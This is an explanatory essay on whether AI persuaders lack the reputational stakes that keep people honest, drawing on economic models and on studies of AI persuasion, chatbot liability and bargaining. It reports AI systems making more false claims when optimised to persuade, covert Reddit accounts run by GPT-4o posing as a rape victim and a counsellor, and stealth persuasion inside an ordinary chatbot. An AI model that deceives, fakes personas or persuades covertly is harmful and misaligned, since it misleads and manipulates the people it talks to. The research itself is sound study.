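Suppose someone sells used kettles on an auction site. They earn £10 on a kettle they describe honestly and £20 on one they falsely describe as nearly new. After each sale there is a 10% chance that they give up selling for some unrelated reason, so an honest seller makes ten sales on average and earns £100. If a seller lies and the first buyer posts a review that puts everyone else off, the seller earns £20 in total.

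Buyers don't always notice a lie, however. If each lie has a chance d of coming out, a seller who lies every time earns on average

20 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − d)).

If buyers have a 5% chance of catching a lie, lying earns the seller £138 on average, compared with £100 from honesty. Honesty pays better only if that chance is above about 11%. Reputation can therefore keep a seller honest even when buyers miss most lies, but not when they miss nearly all of them.

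Reputation also fails if a seller can start again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed a game in which two players earn 1 each if both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2. When nobody can change names, everyone can keep cooperating as long as players have at least an even chance of staying for another round. When new names are free, a player who cheats can return as an apparent newcomer, so cooperation depends on newcomers putting up with bad treatment until they have a record.

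In the kettle example, a lie that always comes out earns the seller an extra £10 today but carries a 90% chance of needing a new name tomorrow. To deter the lie, a new name must therefore cost the seller at least £10 / 0.9, or about £11, perhaps because buyers pay unknown sellers less. Honest newcomers lose this money too. Friedman and Resnick proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better. An entry fee would also deter cheats, but it would shut out people who have little to gain from joining.

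They therefore proposed a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per forum for life, without revealing the person's identity. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, also blame bad behaviour online on disposable identities rather than anonymity itself. They suggest events that people attend in person to get their one pseudonym.

People may care about a pseudonym even when they could drop it. *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) argues that the desire for esteem still disciplines people who use separate identities online. An AI that runs an account will protect the account's good name only if its training or its operator makes it do so. An AI can also easily meet some requirements that take people time and patience. A month of friendly posts takes a person many hours, but software can produce the same for a thousand accounts at once. Fees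 and in-person checks should hold up better against AI than these requirements.

### Cheap talk and vigilance

Economists call a speaker's statements cheap talk when the speaker has no reputation to lose and faces no other penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative. In its model, a speaker who knows more than the listener reports only which range the truth lies in.

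Suppose a kettle's condition is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the number and would like the buyer to believe it is 10 points higher. Exact figures would be useless, because the buyer would subtract 10 points, the seller would then add 20, and so on. But two vague labels can still inform the buyer, with "worn" meaning anything below 30 and "good" meaning the rest. The buyer then assumes a condition of 15 for a worn kettle and 65 for a good one. If the true value is 30, the seller would like the buyer to believe 40, which is equally far from both. The seller therefore prefers "worn" for kettles below 30 and "good" for those above it, and has no reason to lie. If the seller wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the buyer would learn nothing from any set of labels.

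A persuader with a fixed side wants the same conclusion whatever the truth is. A listener who knows this should ignore the persuader's words if they are pure cheap talk. Most arguments aren't purely cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range, with speakers who can hide facts but can't lie at the other end. Listeners can also check some claims against what they already know.

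In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues gave the name "epistemic vigilance" to the way people check both the speaker (is this person competent and honest?) and the message (does it fit with what I know?). They argued that communication is worthwhile only because people have this defence against being misled.

These ideas lead to opposite predictions about how persuasive AI will be. If reputation keeps people honest, an AI should make more false claims than a person, and may win more arguments by doing so. If listeners are vigilant, they should realise that an AI has nothing to lose and discount its claims. Both could happen at once, and whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would depend on which effect was larger.

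### Do AI persuaders make more false claims?

The largest study of the accuracy of AI persuaders is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers had a model with web access check 466,769 of the claims these models made, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated about 81% of them more accurate than inaccurate.

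However, most of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to persuade with facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
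| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Persuasion would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%. A typical conversation would then contain nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

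The lack of a personal reputation can't explain the pattern of inaccurate claims by AI models, although such claims might be expected from a speaker with no reputation. All 19 models tested equally lacked one, but their accuracy differed widely. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later. Changing GPT-4o's instructions lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points, although the model had no more or less to lose than before.

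Optimisation for persuasion is a better explanation. The second model in the table learned to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, and its scores didn't account for accuracy. Suppose one reply would move people 3.0 points but contains two false claims, and another would move them 2.6 points and contains none. A system that scores only persuasion picks the first. If each false claim lowered the score by half a point, the first would score 2.0 and the second would win. Someone who sells to the same customers every week faces a similar penalty without anybody designing it, but a developer has to build one into a model's training.

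The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (−0.7 points, p = 0.16). Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. Models that try to state many facts probably run out of accurate ones.

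Making the models more honest might make them only slightly less persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If this relationship is causal, removing all of the roughly seven false claims from the most persuasive conversations would reduce a 15.9-point effect by only about two points.

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with ordinary participants, who had to argue for randomly assigned answers to questions about science, probability and logic. When the assigned answer was right, the AI made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations, and people did so in 35%. One person wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When the answer was wrong, arguing for it more or less required false statements, and the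 AI made them in 96% of conversations and people in 88%.

These people were anonymous and had no reputation at risk either, so the comparison can't show what effect a reputation would have had. It does show that ignorance can lead to more false claims than having nothing to lose, at least when the facts support the speaker's position.

People seemed to find it harder to argue for something they thought was false. On the last question, human persuaders defending a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen that answer, and 26% if they had rejected it. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and it may only mean that it's hard to think of arguments against what one knows. But people also failed to argue for their assigned answer in 9.1% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for the AI models across all the experiments. Some of them may have been unwilling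 to lie even to a stranger. That reluctance would fit premise 2 of the stakes argument, that people hold back when they have something to lose socially, although here they would be protecting their conscience rather than their reputation.

### Do people believe an AI less?

Jones and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

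The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question. The experiments used different kinds of questions, so only rows from the same experiment can be compared.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, people unsure of their answer (123 people) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, people unsure of their answer (128 people) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
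| 3: AI, people sure of a correct answer (106 people) | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, people sure of a correct answer (97 people) | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, people sure of their answer (140 people) | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human advisor, people sure of their answer (123 people) | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, participants were no less likely to accept the AI's advice after it had given four wrong answers. With feedback, they were much less likely to, but 61% of the unsure participants still accepted the advice of an assistant that had just been wrong four times. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they had so little confidence in their first answer. They had noticed the problem, rating this assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

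Experiment 3 also had a version with no conversation, in which participants saw only a line naming the AI's recommended answer. This persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for a conversation. With feedback, a bad record cut the success rate of the bare recommendation from 25% to 6%. People can evidently learn to distrust a source that is always wrong, but an AI that can argue for its answer still persuades some of them.

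The comparison with human advisors goes against the idea that people discount what an AI tells them. Across all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead on the first question, before either had a record. Of the participants who disagreed with their advisor on that question, 83% gave way to the AI and 50% to a human. The AI didn't face the "dues" that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers. It started with a lot of trust, which its later answers could mostly only reduce.

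Better arguments may explain this, as the AI's messages were about four times as long as people's. The experiments also tested how people use an AI's record, not how they react to learning that it has nothing to lose. In every conversation about the questions in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor", not an AI. Still, 94% of those who talked with the AI in Experiment 4 recognised that it was one. Those with a human advisor guessed no better than chance, and they were persuaded about as often when they thought the advisor was an AI (51%) as when they thought it was a person (47%). This small comparison gives no sign that people trust a machine less because it has no reputation.

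Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people can discount what a speaker says once they know its purpose. Participants in the advice experiments knew only that the advisor might be wrong, and they were poor at telling why. After four wrong answers, they considered honest error about as likely as an instruction to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The difference matters because a deliberate lie about physics, unlike an honest mistake, is a reason to distrust advice about something else.

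People were better at scrutinizing the AI's claims than at scrutinizing the AI as a source, but only when they were confident in their own answers. When participants were 50% confident, the AI's false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones. At 90% confidence, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive. People who had resisted false claims became more suspicious of the AI later only if feedback proved them right. Confidence was also a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

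The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did grow warier of Claude, but they earned money for correct answers. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, so their participants had less reason to keep track of who had misled them. Someone choosing a pension would presumably be more attentive, but might not find out for twenty years whether the advice was good.

The chance that a lie comes out (d in the kettle seller example) is therefore often close to zero, as it was in the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A human persuader would also risk little in such cases, so having no reputation to lose gives an AI much less of an advantage than it would where people check claims.

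### Who pays for a chatbot's false claims?

Even if a chatbot can't lose money or customers, the firm that uses it can. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the website ruled this out once the trip was over. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

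In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, considered the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and said customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it had used, so the case may not have involved a language model.

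German courts have since reached similar results with systems that do generate their own text. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had called its two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither held that title (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026), and the clinic's own web pages had never claimed they did, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026), but the ruling isn't final.

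Two weeks later, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI summaries in its search results that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court denied Google the protection search engines usually have because the summaries contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the court treated them as Google's own. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked. PPC Land reports that Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the company is set to appeal.

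A Chinese court was more lenient toward a chatbot's provider. In 2025, a man asked the chatbot about a university and got details of a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, the chatbot stood by its answer, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG says that under the ruling an AI can't act as its provider's agent, so its promises don't bind the provider. The provider is liable only if it was at fault, for example because it failed to warn users clearly. The chatbot's promise was cheap talk in the strict sense, since it cost nothing to make and bound nobody.

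The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements its AI made about him. In July 2026, Google failed to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A public figure in an American libel case has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how a claimant might prove this when the statement came from an AI tool. This rule is hard to apply if no one at the company had seen the statement.

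### When a firm's stakes discipline its chatbot

Even when a firm is liable, the penalty may be too small to change its behavior much. Suppose every customer misled like Moffatt overpays Air Canada by $650.88, and each one who brings a claim costs it $812.02. The airline would profit unless more than 80% of them (650.88 / 812.02) brought claims, and few people will spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars. This calculation leaves out staff time, bad press and lost customers, which may well matter more to an airline than the damages. In the auction example, the risk of losing all future business made honesty worthwhile even if only one lie in nine was discovered.

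Liability also works better against some false claims than others. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund is on its way will notice when it doesn't arrive. But a customer whom a shop's chatbot wrongly tells that the law never allows refunds on used goods may never learn that this was false. Firms are therefore likely to hear about the errors that promised customers too much. If a shop corrects only those, its chatbot's remaining errors will mostly be in the shop's favour, even if nobody intended this.

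Still, a firm that wants an honest chatbot can correct a false answer for every later customer with one update, whereas a manager who catches a sales agent lying corrects only that agent. Air Canada, for example, told Moffatt that it had noted the misleading words so that it could update its chatbot. But a chatbot's mistake can also mislead thousands of customers before anyone notices it.

Developers have reputations too, but these don't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI was already very well known, with a reputation to protect, when it released the version of GPT-4o that turned out to be more persuasive and less accurate. Its customers may not have noticed the drop in accuracy, because it showed up in tests where researchers had told the model to persuade people. False political claims also rarely give anyone grounds to sue. A wrong figure for the cost of a housing policy misleads many voters slightly,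 but none of them could show a court a specific financial loss.

A developer has even less influence over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, with a second model that picked its most persuasive replies. The combination was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Meta, which makes Llama, can't retrain or withdraw copies that other people are running, so bad publicity for Meta wouldn't change what those copies write. A business that runs a copy under its own name is still answerable for it, as the clinic in Hamm was for its chatbot.

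Covert accounts remove that safeguard as well. If a platform exposes a fake account, its operator loses only the account and can open another. Hired campaigns add a firm between the false claim and whoever benefits from it, but they can sometimes be traced. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that a Chinese court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements there. Shoppers who had believed the posts received none of that money.

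Like AI, people who write fake reviews from throwaway accounts have no reputation at stake, so having none doesn't make AI more persuasive than they are. But a campaign run by people needs employees, some of whom may refuse to write a lie or may tell a journalist about it afterwards. An operator who uses AI needs far fewer employees.

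## What a speaker with nothing to lose cannot offer

People can persuade others by putting something at risk. Premise 3 of the stakes argument, that holding back makes a speaker less persuasive, leaves this out and covers only how social stakes handicap a speaker. Suppose a woman who owns a shop in the city centre tells her neighbours that the council should ban cars there. She could lose customers, and the other shopkeepers may stop speaking to her, so her neighbours have reason to think she means it. A chatbot has nothing to lose by making the same argument, so it can't give them that reason, even if it can give them more facts about traffic.

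### What stakes add to an argument

Economists would call the shopkeeper's stand a costly signal. Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for job applicants who use a degree to show employers their ability. A signal is informative when only a sincere speaker would find it worth sending.

Suppose a shop earns £10 on each kettle and promises £30 to any customer whose kettle breaks within two years. If its kettles are good and 5% of them break, the promise costs an average of £1.50 per kettle, and the shop still earns £8.50. If they are bad and half of them break, the promise costs an average of £15 per kettle, and the shop loses £5. Only a shop with good kettles can afford the promise, so customers can believe it.

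The shop's chatbot can make this promise as well as a human agent can, because the shop pays either way. Embarrassment and effort are harder for someone else to take on for the speaker. Admitting to colleagues that you fell for a scam is humiliating, and few people would put themselves through that for a made-up story. A long handwritten letter to a councillor shows that the writer cared enough to give up an evening. A language model's letter isn't evidence of that kind of care, and if councillors can't tell the two apart, the human letter becomes less persuasive too.

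Vouching means staking one's name on a claim, so the speaker pays only if the claim turns out to be false. Suppose a friend recommends a plumber. The friend earns gratitude worth g, but loses trust worth L if the plumber is bad and the listener finds out. If p is the friend's confidence in the plumber and d is the chance that bad work comes to light, the recommendation is worth making only when

g > (1 − p) × d × L.

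The listener can therefore infer that p is at least 1 − g / (d × L). If the gratitude (g) is worth £5, the trust (L) is worth £50 and bad plumbing always shows (d = 1), the friend must be at least 90% confident to make the recommendation. If bad plumbing shows only one time in five, 50% is enough. Vouching therefore adds most to claims that listeners can check later. When L is zero, the listener can infer nothing about the speaker's confidence from the recommendation.

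Social pressure works through the approval and disapproval of people who matter to the listener. Gerber, Green and Larimer measured its effect in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008). Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they sent about 80,000 households one of four letters and sent nothing to about 100,000 others. Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

| Letter | Turnout |
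|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Civic duty, plus a notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
| Civic duty, plus the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Civic duty, plus the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated list after the election. The letter that appealed only to duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, while the prospect of neighbours finding out who had voted raised it by 8.1. The letters encouraged something most people already approved of, so the results are weaker evidence about changing opinions.

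The people who sent these letters were strangers writing to thousands of households at once, so they had no social stakes in the exchange. The pressure came from the risk to the recipients' standing among their neighbours. An AI with the same public records could write equally effective letters. Social pressure therefore fits the objection to premise 3 less well than costly signals and vouching do, because it depends on the listener's stakes rather than the speaker's. An AI usually lacks access to the people whose opinion the listener cares about, and its own disapproval probably counts for little.

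From their shared history, a listener knows how often a friend has been right, and the friend knows which arguments the listener cares about. The listener also finds it harder to refuse a friend, because the two expect to meet again and may need favours from each other. The relationship helps even before any argument starts, because people are more likely to open a message from a friend than one from a stranger.

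Most experiments that compare AI with people leave out these social stakes, including the one in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers. Those results show that AI is better at presenting a case, but not that it would be more persuasive than someone's own sister.

### How models and people try to persuade

Language models persuade mostly by giving reasons, which work even when the speaker has nothing at stake. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how models try to influence users who have only asked for information or advice. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using a language model to play the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative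 or upset. They told the answering model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in the others.

Another model labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply, choosing from a list of 40. For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 of the most popular human comments on the same posts. Although the models had not been told to persuade, 99.96% of their replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human comments. The table shows some of the differences in how often each technique appeared.

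| Technique | Models minus people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 |
| Framing | +29.4 |
| Encouraging reflection | +18.6 |
| Evidence | +11.2 |
| Building an alliance with the user | +9.4 |
| Testimony from non-experts | −7.8 |
| Appeals to negative emotion | −10.3 |

People also used time pressure and appeals to what others would approve of, which models rarely or never used. Only people made threats. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models either lack the social leverage for these techniques or learn in training to avoid them. Training seems the better explanation for time pressure, because inventing a deadline takes no social leverage. For personal testimony, models' lack of personal experience may matter more than training.

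When the researchers told models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose by 8.4 points and framing by 18.4, while encouragement to reflect almost disappeared. The models didn't switch to social pressure. They did adapt to the topic, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Qwen3, a Chinese model, used more affirmation and positive emotion than the others and came closest to the human pattern.

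The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds because giving a reason counts as a logical appeal, and helpful answers usually include reasons. Longer replies also have room for more techniques. The labels are less reliable for AI replies than for human comments. Agreement between two human annotators averaged 0.60 across techniques for AI replies and 0.91 for Reddit comments, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The audit didn't measure whether the techniques changed anyone's mind.

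### Invented lives and borrowed names

An AI that has no experiences can still invent them. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posed, among other things, as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of real users.

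Readers tend to believe someone who talks about being raped, partly because doing so is painful and risky. The AI faked this costly signal, gaining the credibility without taking the risk. This worked because readers had no practical way to check who was behind the account.

It isn't clear how much the invented lives helped. In an OpenAI test with similar posts, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The gap between that and the covert study's 98th percentile is large, about 1.3 standard deviations on a bell curve. But the test used contractors' ratings, while the covert study measured whether forum users changed their minds, and the two compared the model with different people.

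AI can also imitate a relationship. In a week of WhatsApp chats run by Gressel and colleagues, it did so with volunteers who thought they were talking to a person. Companion apps can delay a goodbye even when users know they are talking to an AI. A companion can remember a shared history and promise to be there tomorrow, but it can't lose a friend by giving bad advice unless the firm behind it has given it something to lose when a user leaves.

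Political campaigns try to borrow a known person's name for their chatbots. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes firms that train chatbots to sound like a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the models work from campaign-approved material, and some are used to try to change voters' minds. Even Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who says he is personally opposed to AI, decided to use the chatbots.

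When a chatbot speaks in a candidate's name, the candidate has something to lose from what it says. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm Scale to Win works for progressive campaigns, told NPR that users can lead chatbots to write "some pretty horrific things", which is worse in a candidate's voice. A careful campaign will therefore limit what its chatbot may write, so the chatbot will hold back much as a person would. Firms that sell these chatbots also report that their clients don't want publicity, partly because nobody knows how voters will react. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a penalty for using AI, found by asking people in the US and UK to imagine a message from either a campaigner or a campaign's chatbot.

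Sending a message in someone's name also adds little persuasive force if the listener doubts that the person is really behind it. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she had no idea who was on the other side. She therefore can't tell whether the candidate would vouch for what the texts say.

### Getting people to listen

Tadepalli thinks the main reason AI has so little visible effect outside experiments is that participants in experiments have already agreed to a conversation. A canvasser at the door can rely on people finding it awkward to refuse someone face to face, but a chatbot can't.

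To test how many people would agree to such a conversation, researchers at Yale placed Facebook advertisements offering a dollar to anyone who would discuss politics with an AI. Of about 8,000 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. Even if the chatbot had changed one mind in five, it would have changed about 15. The letter with the neighbours' voting records, sent to 8,000 people, would have brought about 650 extra voters to the polls if it worked as well as it did in Michigan. Most people ignore most Facebook advertisements, though, so the low response isn't specific to AI.

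Text messages do slightly better. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to a chatbot and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for at least an hour, or 17 to 34 people out of 10,000. Vector Political, which sells such chatbots, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 50 to 200 people out of 10,000. Even these higher numbers are small, and a vendor has a reason to quote its better results.

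Simon also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, notes that the same research found traditional methods easier to scale up. AI's lower cost doesn't help a campaign much if it can't find enough people willing to talk.

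The evidence from elections is weaker. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But advertisements are one-way messages, so their failure is little evidence about conversation, and Republicans might have done worse without them. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, published in 2024. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is better evidence about attention, since the operators had few scruples and still found almost no audience, but the models they used are now old.

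Linch weighs the experiments against the apparent lack of AI influence elsewhere and puts current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader. That estimate seems reasonable for open persuasion, where someone would probably notice large effects, but less convincing for covert persuasion. The Zurich accounts changed minds without readers knowing an AI was involved, and a more careful operator might never have told anyone.

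### Persuasion that doesn't need permission

One reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that people don't have to agree to a political conversation if an AI can slip its arguments into one they are already having. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They paid 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built, similar to ChatGPT, for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without this instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

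| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

(A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's views are spread. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

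Lack of opportunity was part of the problem. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never came across the subject. Velez and colleagues had even added economic news and suggested topics to the platform after five weeks because so few people had seen the arguments. To estimate the effect on people who did see them, they divided the average effect by the increase in exposure, which was 51 percentage points:

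0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but their views changed no more. A passing mention probably gives people too little information to change their minds. The effect of the arguments also seems to fade. Among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of seeing the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations, although that comparison was not randomised.

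Timing explains part of the difference between covert and open persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while much of the covert persuasion had happened days or weeks earlier. The effects Hackenburg and colleagues found also shrank greatly over several months. Surveying both groups again in the spring would give a fairer comparison.

The experiment is also relevant to relationships, since participants had a month to get used to the chatbot before it tried to persuade them. Their average trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Those who trusted it more moved further, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Planning trips with an assistant for a month doesn't create much of a friendship, and a companion app might do better.

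Covert persuasion also had a downside for the operator. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably have more influence but lose more users. However, Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot only a restrained instruction and told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive material. A company could instead train its model to persuade, which the experiment didn't test.

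Everyday advice is a harder case for sceptics, because the user asks for the AI's view. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to look for political information.

But such questions are a small part of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics or social issues. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on politics or social issues, and two or three about elections.

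People ask for advice on shopping, health and work far more readily than they agree to a political debate, and they often have weaker opinions on these topics. In an experiment that 虎嗅网 mentions, an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose it. If half would have picked that book anyway, the recommendation influenced nearly one person in five. Someone who asks an assistant which kettle to buy has already decided to listen. If the kettle turned out to be bad, a friend who had recommended it would keep hearing about it, but the assistant's maker would probably never find out.

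## Bargaining between people and AI agents

A persuader has to get people to listen, but in a negotiation both sides already want something from each other and only have to agree on terms. The side that loses less by waiting usually gets the better price. In practice, people are slightly less generous to an AI than to another person, and many models concede more than they need to, even though an AI that never finds haggling tiring or embarrassing ought to bargain well.

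### Why patience is power

Suppose the owner of a used car would accept as little as £4,000 for it, and a buyer would pay up to £5,000. Any price in between suits them both, so they are bargaining over how to split £1,000. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a game in which two sides take turns to propose a split. If one side rejects a proposal, it makes its own in the next round. The game can go on forever, but a deal loses value with each round of delay. Each side has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a deal's value left to it after one round. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, £500 in the next round is worth £450 now.

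Many threats to hold out aren't credible in this game. Suppose the buyer expects to get £500 in the next round and threatens to reject £480 now. The owner can ignore the threat, because £500 in the next round is worth only £450 to the buyer now. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives a short proof that only one division remains once we rule out threats that a side wouldn't want to carry out.

To find it, let x be the share that the first mover keeps when proposing, and y the share that the second mover keeps when proposing. Their discount factors are d₁ and d₂. By waiting a round, the second mover can get y, which is worth d₂ × y now. The first mover therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. The same reasoning applies when the second mover proposes:

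x = 1 − d₂ × y

y = 1 − d₁ × x

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁ × d₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, so an owner who moves first sells the car for £4,526. If an AI agent with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the first offer to the same buyer instead, it gets 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, and the price rises to £4,917. The agent gets more because each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 10% for the buyer but only 1% for the agent. Moving first hardly matters in this case, as the agent would get 91% even if the buyer made the first offer.

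*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

### Whose patience counts

The agent doesn't own the car, however. If the owner needs money by Friday, a delay hurts them just as much when an AI negotiates for them. Using the owner's discount factor of 0.9 in the formula brings the share back to 53%. The AI only spares the owner some effort and awkwardness in each round.

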